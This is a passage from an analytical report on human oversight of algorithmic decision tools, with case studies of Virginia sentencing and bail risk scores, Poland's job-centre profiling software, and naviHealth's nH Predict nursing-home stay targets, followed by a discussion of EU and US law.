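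Virginia's record is longer. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a score that the state introduced in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences when the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. For those with the lowest scores, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended "diversion", which meant probation or a lighter sentence than the guidelines would otherwise advise.

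Judges followed this advice in only 44% of cases, and the share fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In the first two years, defendants just inside the low-risk group received sentences about 23% shorter than those just outside it, but in most later periods the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the training wore off, or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful. One Virginia judge, speaking to other researchers, compared using the score to going to a psychic.

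Virginia judges could reject the risk score's advice without explaining why or hurting their compliance record. They had to write a justification only if they sentenced outside the guidelines, and the score added diversion to the permitted sentences without removing the original jail or prison term. A judge who ignored a recommendation for diversion therefore still counted as complying. Compliance with the guidelines stayed at about 80%, and in 2009 it became part of the review that decides whether judges keep their posts. An official who watched only the compliance rate would not have noticed judges relying less on the risk score.

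### What Virginia's judges did with their discretion

The judges' departures from the score followed a pattern. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older ones. Women and unemployed people also received it more often. Among defendants outside the low-risk group, black defendants were about three points less likely to receive it than comparable white defendants. (Prosecutors share responsibility for these patterns, because most sentences follow a plea deal.)

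Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only nine. Many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, which gives them a reason for leniency even if the prediction is right. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation found that if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by four.

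The score did not detectably reduce reoffending, which may be partly because judges were lenient towards the young. These overrides were not necessarily all mistakes, because a sentence can have purposes other than preventing crime. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. If an employer lets overseers pursue aims that the machine's output does not reflect, an override made for such an aim should not count as a prediction error.

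Virginia's separate score for sex offenders supports Albright's explanation. Officials designed the score only to permit longer sentences for people who scored high. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when a low score supported the decision, because a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

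### Did the overrides beat the score?

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for testing whether overrides are good, because the law gives judges a narrower aim. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping *misconduct*, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, as low as possible. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

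A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by jailing more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. A judge who is stricter than the recommendation but ranks defendants in the same order as the score would have the same misconduct rate as the score.

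Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody saw what they would have done if released. The misconduct rate for the whole group can still be estimated, because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges on similar shifts saw a similar mix of people. Suppose one judge released 85% of the low-scoring group and 16% of those released went on to misconduct, while a more lenient judge released 95% and saw 18%. Misconduct rises by two points for every ten extra points of release, so a judge who released the whole group would have seen a rate of about 19%. If the judge under review released the same number of people and saw 20%, that judge did slightly worse than the score would have.

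These numbers are invented. The real analysis used all the judges and repeated the calculation at many cut-offs. It assumes that the trend continues up to full release, which is plausible because many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the random assignment, the data would have been almost useless, because anywhere from none to 98% of the judges might have done worse than the score, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

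Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the risk score and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin. They reported the same headline results when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

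Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where police look. But the results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates or only violent offences, and for defendants of different races and ages. The weaker judges were therefore probably not just pursuing some other goal.

The city's result does not hold everywhere. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the judge received the risk score in only some cases. Having the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and in a later analysis the score's recommendations alone did worse than the judge. Whether overrides help or harm on average therefore depends on the score and the judge, and an organisation would have to measure this for itself.

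### What the better judges had in common

The successful judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have been hard to identify in advance. They had about as much experience as the other judges, similar political affiliations and similar release rates. They overruled the score about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

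The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the score left out. Before the hearing, judges read a report that could mention that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the warnings that court staff had added to the report.

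The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants whom the score rated as low risk. This did not detectably reduce misconduct. An overseer of an AI may react the same way after one alarming failure and reject sound recommendations for weeks.

### When the label changes the correction

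Overseers can also treat the same recommendation differently depending on where they think it came from. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical suggested grades for the same student work. Some believed an AI had suggested the grades, and others believed a human grader had.

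When a suggested grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. Parker reports that the resulting gap in fairness was 22% larger under the AI label. The researchers think experts respect a colleague's harshness as a professional judgement but feel free to undo a machine's.

The experts may have been right to correct the "AI" more. If the suggested grades were too harsh, the mistake may have been deferring to a supposed colleague. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had the opposite bias and corrected the model less often, perhaps because they were guessing at strangers' test results, whereas the graders were experts in the task. An employer could check for either bias by hiding the source of a sample of recommendations until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

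### Do reasons improve overrides?

Requiring judges to give a reason makes every override harder, but it improves the remaining overrides only if judges drop their bad ones first. Judges probably drop the overrides they feel least strongly about, and a judge alarmed by a recent violent crime may feel very strongly about a bad one. In the mid-Atlantic city, good and bad judges overruled the score at similar rates and for similar defendants, so the requirement might have deterred both groups about equally. Fewer overrides would still have helped there, because the average one did harm. In Dane County, where the judge did better than the score, the same requirement could have made decisions worse.

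Public pressure on judges offers a rough comparison. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges were following the score more often without using it any better.

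People's stated reasons may also have little to do with how they reached a decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts and reports that they invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the competing pressures on them. A rule that requires an explanation only for departures would not affect this habit, because a judge who cites a high score to jail someone is following the advice.

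Judges' reasons could be more valuable if courts analyzed them as data. The city's judges made roughly 6,800 overrides in three and a half years. If they had chosen "out-of-state address" as the reason for 5% of them, an auditor would have had about 340 cases, far more than any single judge could provide. The auditor could check whether released defendants with such addresses missed court more often, and tell every judge the answer. None of the courts in these studies is known to have tried this.

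### Should only proven overseers be allowed to overrule?

Letting only the 10% of judges who beat the score overrule it seems sensible but would be difficult, because it is hard to tell them from the 90% who do worse. Angelova and colleagues can estimate these shares for the group, but they warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify who is good. The average judge in the study made only about 110 overrides, so chance has a large effect on each judge's results.

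If a court had a test that recognised 80% of the good judges and wrongly passed 20% of the others, it would pass five of the roughly six good judges among the 62, and about 11 of the other 56. About two thirds of the judges who kept the power to overrule would then use it badly, compared with nine in ten without the test. But the court would have taken the power away from 46 judges, including one good one, based on an unreliable test. It could not use experience instead, since experience did not distinguish the two groups.

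Such a calculation also leaves out that judges who lost the power could no longer overrule the score when it failed in some new way, and would get less practice at forming their own views. A milder measure would be to keep every judge's right to object but require a second person's agreement when a judge with a poor record wants to overrule the score. The court could also teach the weaker judges what the better ones look at, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for defendants' finances.

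An organisation that wants to compare its overseers should assign cases to them at random. Otherwise a reviewer who gets difficult cases will look worse than a colleague who gets easy ones. Random assignment takes little effort when several people share a queue of an AI's recommendations, and it lets the organisation estimate what would have happened in some of the cases whose outcome it cannot see.

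## Polish job centres: a right to override that was almost never used

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups, or profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Staff could change the result if they explained why, but they rarely did so, only about once in 170 cases in the first months. Judges in Kentucky also had to explain themselves when they demanded bail against the recommendation, yet many went back to doing so.

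The software scored a questionnaire and was far simpler than a modern AI. The case is still relevant to AI because much of what discouraged staff from overriding it was their working conditions and how the software handled changes, rather than how it calculated the score.

### From an interview to a profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and education. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the answers on a screen that the labour ministry advised counsellors to hide from the person.

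Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability". In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list many of the scores. People got 4 points if their main reason for registering was health insurance, and 7 if they thought that they had no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for them. Being a woman added 1 point.

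The table combines their cut-offs with the planned and actual size of each group, taken from *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021).

| Profile | Points | Help on offer | Planned share | Actual share, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement | 15% | about 2% |
| II | 23–59 | Widest range, including training and subsidised jobs | 70% | 63–68% |
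| III | 60 or more | A few special programmes, rarely available | 15% | 29–35% |

The third profile shut people out of most help, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Its one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work, so some people may have preferred it. The unemployed had no right to appeal their profile, so if the software assigned the wrong one, they depended on the counsellor to change it.

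### How rarely staff changed a profile

The software recorded every change counsellors made to a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that, according to ministry figures, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. About half of the counsellors had never changed one, and in almost a third of job centres nobody had.

That often-quoted figure covers only about the first six months. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share of corrected profiles at below 4%, so staff probably made more changes later, though corrections were still rare.

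In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the ministry's count. If "usually" means three times in four, the average counsellor corrected nearly 60% of the results that seemed wrong. A correction rate below 4% would then mean that fewer than 7% of results seemed wrong. Yet Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Counsellors may have exaggerated how often they made corrections. They may also have adjusted jobseekers' answers during the interview to get a profile they could accept.

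### Why staff let results stand

Research on over-reliance has mostly looked for its causes in the overseer's mind. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that the setting matters too, and groups the causes in the Polish case under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The team's earlier papers contain examples that fit each group.

The ministry gave counsellors a mixed message. It left the final decision to them, but it had introduced the software partly because it considered their judgement too subjective. Its handbook said they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This presented overrides as a way to catch dishonest applicants and gave little encouragement to counsellors who thought the questionnaire itself was wrong.

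Counsellors had almost no time to consider an override. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. If typing the justification for an override took two minutes, which is a guess, it would have made the average interview nearly 40% longer. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where people may not have wanted to talk about an illness or a criminal record.

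Professionalism concerns how counsellors understood their own role. This varied widely in the survey. Under the same national rules, some counsellors always corrected a result they thought was wrong and others never did.

The software made overrides conspicuous. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a reason, which the ministry could check, and saw a warning highlighted in green that the system registered all changes. A counsellor who accepted a bad result did not have to explain anything. Overriding a result therefore meant more work and scrutiny for the counsellor, while accepting a wrong one had almost no personal consequences.

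Money may also have discouraged overrides, although the researchers do not list it as a reason they were so rare. Job centres with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses, and staff tended to give programme places to the most promising candidates. Moving someone from the third profile to the second made them eligible for more programmes but did not guarantee a place. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any such help. A counsellor could therefore reasonably have doubted that an override would achieve much.

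### Informal ways round the score

Counsellors could also influence a profile less visibly, by choosing which answers to tick from options the jobseeker could not see.

Some of this was unavoidable because the questionnaire was poor. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work, but the list of answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. In the survey, 61% of counsellors said that in at least half of their interviews they heard an answer that was not on the list. When a homeless person came in, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to keep asking questions until the person mentioned a difficulty on the list, such as poor health.

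Staff also changed the questions. In at least half of their interviews, 82% of counsellors reworded some questions and 62% changed the order. Some skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Others had to interpret conditional replies, for example from someone who would commute three hours a day if the pay were high enough.

Such choices could decide the outcome. Suppose a person has 55 points from the other questions and gives a vague answer about the chances of finding a job. If the counsellor ticks "I have no chance of finding work – the employment agency should find me work", the total rises to 62 and the person is placed in the third profile. If the counsellor instead ticks the option about having a chance but needing support, the total stays at 55 and the person is placed in the second. The ministry's records would list the counsellor as agreeing with the software in both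 cases.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that counsellors sometimes used the answers to influence the result, but nobody knows how often. A counsellor who reworded a confusing question was not necessarily resisting the software, and 66% of counsellors thought unemployed people had trouble answering some questions. The low override rate therefore doesn't prove staff deferred to the software in the other cases.

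Informal correction is a poor substitute for an open override, however, because it leaves no recorded reason for an auditor to read and no sign that the questionnaire needs repair. It also lets prejudice go unnoticed. Some counsellors, for instance, made sure that homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score, which exempted them from having to look for work but excluded them from most programmes. If an employer makes it too troublesome to override an AI, staff may start altering its inputs instead.

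### Silence as proof of quality

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues analysed the scoring and found little reason to think the profiles were usually right, so the low override rate can't be taken as good news.

Profiling tools in other countries usually predict how likely someone is to stay unemployed, so officials can compare the prediction with what happens. The Polish designers instead treated employability as a hidden trait, as psychologists treat intelligence. They relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to a set of questions correlate, and repeatedly changed the points given for each answer to raise it. For the questions about readiness to work, alpha rose from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to over 0.7, the usual minimum. But answers can correlate without showing who will find a job. Speaking no foreign language added 7 points, while being out of work for one to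 two years, a well-known obstacle, added only 2.

The designers also decided in advance what share of people should be in each profile. They first aimed for 20%, 60% and 20%, then for 15%, 70% and 15%, and set the boundaries between profiles to match. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur quote an internal report that justified the original split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". A person's profile depended partly on a decision about how to divide a limited budget.

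The designers never properly tested whether the score measured employability. They argued instead that the tool worked because it did not provoke mass opposition from job centre staff, and that staff would correct a profile when it was wrong. Since staff had corrected only 0.58% of profiles, the tool appeared to be accurate. Yet the ministry acknowledged in its own documents that staff avoided corrections. In November 2014 it tried to encourage corrections by adding a list of ready-made reasons for changing a profile. Staff probably corrected a larger share of profiles in later years, but the researchers do not show that the list was the cause.

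These faults show the danger of treating acceptance as evidence of accuracy. The software discouraged overrides, and the ministry then took the lack of overrides as a sign that the software worked. The faults do not show how many profiles were wrong, because employability had no clear definition to check them against.

### How the system ended

The ministry refused to publish the scoring, arguing that people would cheat if they knew it. Someone leaked documents from the job centres to the press. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, used them in a lawsuit to obtain the algorithm and won in April 2016.

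Poland's human rights commissioner separately challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against them in 2018. The tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the system used. It did not rule on whether the profiles were accurate. The Supreme Audit Office also found that shutting the third group out of most help was discriminatory. The government withdrew the system in 2019. The leak probably contributed more to the withdrawal than all the recorded overrides.

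### What European law now requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two main duties on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

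Under the original text, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 in areas such as public services. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the act divides duties between providers and deployers. The act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to address the bias, and that providers should have to show that their measures work. Otherwise a provider might only add a notice to the manual.

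Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful person can also make a mistake. A court would need a pattern of decisions, and would probably have to rely on experts to examine evidence such as how quickly overseers approved each case. Many cases also have no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. They want the technical standards under the act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including people's tendency to reject good advice.

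### Would these rules have changed anything?

The AI Act would probably not have covered the Polish system, because a fixed list of points is unlikely to meet its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier take a similar view of the German company SCHUFA's credit scores.

The act would cover a similar system that did use AI, but its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias would not address the main problem. Polish counsellors were already critical of the algorithm, and more awareness would not have given them more time or removed the warning from the screen.

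Other parts of the act might have helped more. The ministry resembled a provider because it controlled the software's development, and the job centres, which belonged to local government, resembled deployers. A regulator could have asked the ministry whether software that warned staff only when they disagreed with it allowed effective oversight. It could also have asked the job centres whether a counsellor with 234 clients had the "necessary support". But the act sets no maximum caseload, so the answer would have depended on how strict the regulator was.

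European data protection law may be the stronger tool because it applies whether or not software counts as AI. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person could decide otherwise. A profile that staff accepted in more than 99% of cases might well meet that test. But the law also allows automated decisions if national legislation authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, so Poland could have kept the system by passing a better statute.

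*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), likewise covers automated decisions in general, not just AI. But the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions, so its guidance would not have bound a Polish job centre.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations must keep assessing whether human control works, because ineffective oversight can leave people worse off. A job centre could have done this by having experienced counsellors re-interview 200 people from the third profile without seeing their scores. At 20 minutes each, the interviews would have taken less than 70 hours. If the counsellors had recommended more help for 40 of the 200, and staff had originally changed only one or two such profiles, the ministry could no longer have cited the lack of overrides as evidence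 that its software worked.

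## A US health insurer: staff held to the algorithm's prediction

Managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, expected staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. The Polish counsellors had no target for agreeing with their software.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth works for UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, and for rivals such as Humana. These insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. The government pays them a fixed sum per member, so they save money when a patient goes home sooner.

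Most public information about naviHealth's targets comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT. Their four articles from 2023, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, draw on internal documents and interviews with staff.

### From a prediction to a decision

The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing home. A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnosis and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and within minutes produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

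The case manager then collects the medical records and either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A physician reviewer makes the final decision. Only the physician has the authority to overrule the prediction, but the case manager usually knows the patient better.

In 2021 case managers complained that physicians were rejecting their requests for more time, even for patients who still needed daily infusions. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case. If the supervisor was right, the physician had the authority to overrule the prediction but did not know enough about the patient to do it well.

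Decisions could follow the prediction closely even before UnitedHealth owned the company. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress or reach the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

### What a 1% target leaves

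In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it tightened the limit to less than 1%. On a 20-day stay, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five hours, so a case manager who had to meet either limit for each patient could not add even one day.

The company applied the limit to the total for all of a case manager's patients, which allowed slightly more flexibility with individual patients. STAT describes a case manager with 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 20 days for each, the total would be 540 days, and the 1% limit would allow 5.4 extra days. The case manager could keep one patient for five extra days, or five patients for one extra day each, if everyone else left on the predicted date.

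A single complicated case could far exceed the 1% allowance. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Those 16 days equal the combined 1% allowance for 80 patients with 20-day predictions.

The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. These early departures let case managers allow other patients longer stays. If a patient with a 20-day prediction relapses and returns to hospital after five days, the case manager's score improves and there are 15 days to use for others. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the two limits may not be directly comparable.

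A case manager can also miss the target by chance. As an invented example, suppose the predictions are right on average, but patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who handles 500 patients a year, each with a 20-day prediction, and gives all of them exactly the right care would exceed the 3% limit in about 5% of years and the 1% limit in about 29%. If the predictions were one day too short on average, the same case manager would almost always exceed the 1% limit. Such a target therefore punishes staff for correcting a systematic error in the algorithm. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate its predictions are.

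Unlike blame for mistakes, a target for agreement adds a penalty for every override, including correct ones. In the earlier example with penalties of 1 for a wrong acceptance and 4 for a wrong override, an extra penalty of 1 would raise the overseer's threshold for overruling the machine from 80% to (4 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 100%. The overseer then gains nothing by overruling it, even when certain that it is wrong.

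### How managers used the target

Former case managers told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, was fired in 2023. She said the reasons included the length-of-stay target and late paperwork, and she blamed the late paperwork on her caseload.

Managers discouraged disagreement in other ways too. A training document covered how case managers should respond if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people, and the document included the question "Why would this patient be any different?" Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed against a decision to stop paying, and Lynch recalled being warned that the number was too high.

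UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that medical directors decide whether to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons.

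This reply is compatible with the documents, since physicians can make every final decision while the people who prepare their files work under a target. Using a prediction to look into long stays would also be sensible if supervisors accepted good reasons for them, but the former staff said supervisors did not accept as a reason that a patient was still too ill to leave. STAT interviewed only a handful of these staff, mostly anonymously, but the targets appear in company documents.

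The company also had a legitimate reason to question long stays, because some nursing homes had kept patients longer than necessary to earn more. Several former employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

In November 2023 naviHealth gave staff more freedom to approve requests for nursing-home care. According to one employee, managers then asked staff to list their approvals for long-term nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction. Like the warning in the Polish software, such a list would bring staff more scrutiny for one decision, in this case approval, than for the other.

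### Why the rise in denials does not settle the cause

*Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, shows how often insurers refused requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of these requests in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed.

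UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth in 2021, so the timing is consistent with the suspicion that naviHealth was responsible. But the figures count refusals to admit patients to a facility, while the 1% target was for how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Two current or former employees told STAT that naviHealth had used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

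The subcommittee's figures for each type of facility, including those for Humana and for CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, complicate the picture further:

| Share of admission requests refused | UnitedHealthcare, 2019 | UnitedHealthcare, 2022 | Humana, 2019 | Humana, 2022 | CVS, 2019 | CVS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes with skilled care | 1.4% | 12.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
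| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 39.3% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealth has stated in court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. But UnitedHealthcare's refusals also rose steeply for these facilities, which account for about 40% of its additional refusals (calculated by multiplying the rates by the number of requests). If the company's statement is true, something other than nH Predict probably caused that part of the increase.

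Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its refusal rate for nursing homes fell slightly. UnitedHealthcare started from a much lower rate than its rivals and may partly have been catching up. It was also introducing other software. In early 2021 it tested a model that separated requests that could be approved automatically from those that needed human review. According to the minutes of a company meeting, reviews became faster and refusals increased, and the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

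None of this rules out nH Predict as a cause, since UnitedHealthcare's refusals grew fastest for nursing homes, where naviHealth did use the algorithm and refusals rose ninefold. A better test would compare how long similar patients stayed before and after naviHealth tightened its target.

More recent figures suggest that little has improved. In July 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about two reports that the health department's inspector general had published the month before. In June 2024 the insurer refused 12.9% of requests for nursing homes and 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. Sixteen smaller insurers refused an average of 41% of inpatient rehabilitation requests. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-home refusals that patients or their care providers appealed.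 This suggests that nearly all of those refusals were wrong, but people probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower.

### The lawsuit

The same caution applies to the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in November 2023. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 patients, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which is weak evidence about the other 99,800 patients.

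A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, but let the claims for breach of contract proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the algorithm made them instead. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and a target for how closely staff agree with the algorithm could be important evidence.

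On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). These records could show whether the physicians had targets too. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict, but not the algorithm's source code or data. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

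In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums as well as for denied care. They argue that members overpaid because they did not get the human review they had been promised (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court allowed the defence on 1 September (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth denied all liability (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint*, 2026).

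In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. In September, the court postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates, so any trial may start later than that.

### Does any rule reach the targets?

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, rather than on an algorithm that does not account for them. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

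California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also forbids insurers from using software that relies solely on data about groups or that replaces a clinician's judgement. The act would probably not protect most naviHealth patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

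These rules cover decisions about individual patients, but naviHealth set its target for an average. An insurer can have a physician sign every denial and still judge the staff who prepare the files by how closely their totals match the algorithm's predictions. California's act does not restrict such targets, and neither do the federal rules that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes. In 2024, the subcommittee's staff recommended requiring insurers' internal committees to prevent software from unduly influencing reviewers. In their July 2026 letter, the two senators were still asking UnitedHealthcare what policies it had to prevent this.

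*Fox v. Bowen* (1987) may be the court ruling that comes closest to covering the performance targets. The judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment and that nobody may deny them care based on unauthorised rules of thumb. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that building an algorithm into performance targets violates this ruling. UnitedHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually.

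A regulator could check whether a target influenced decisions by comparing patients' actual stays with the predictions. People recover at different speeds, so many should leave well before or after the predicted date. If an unusually large share left on exactly the predicted date, and that share grew after naviHealth tightened its limit, the target was probably influencing decisions. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for the average stay before it told patients that coverage would end, but they would need the actual and predicted stay for each patient to detect this pattern.

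## Airport baggage screening: planted errors as a test of the reviewer

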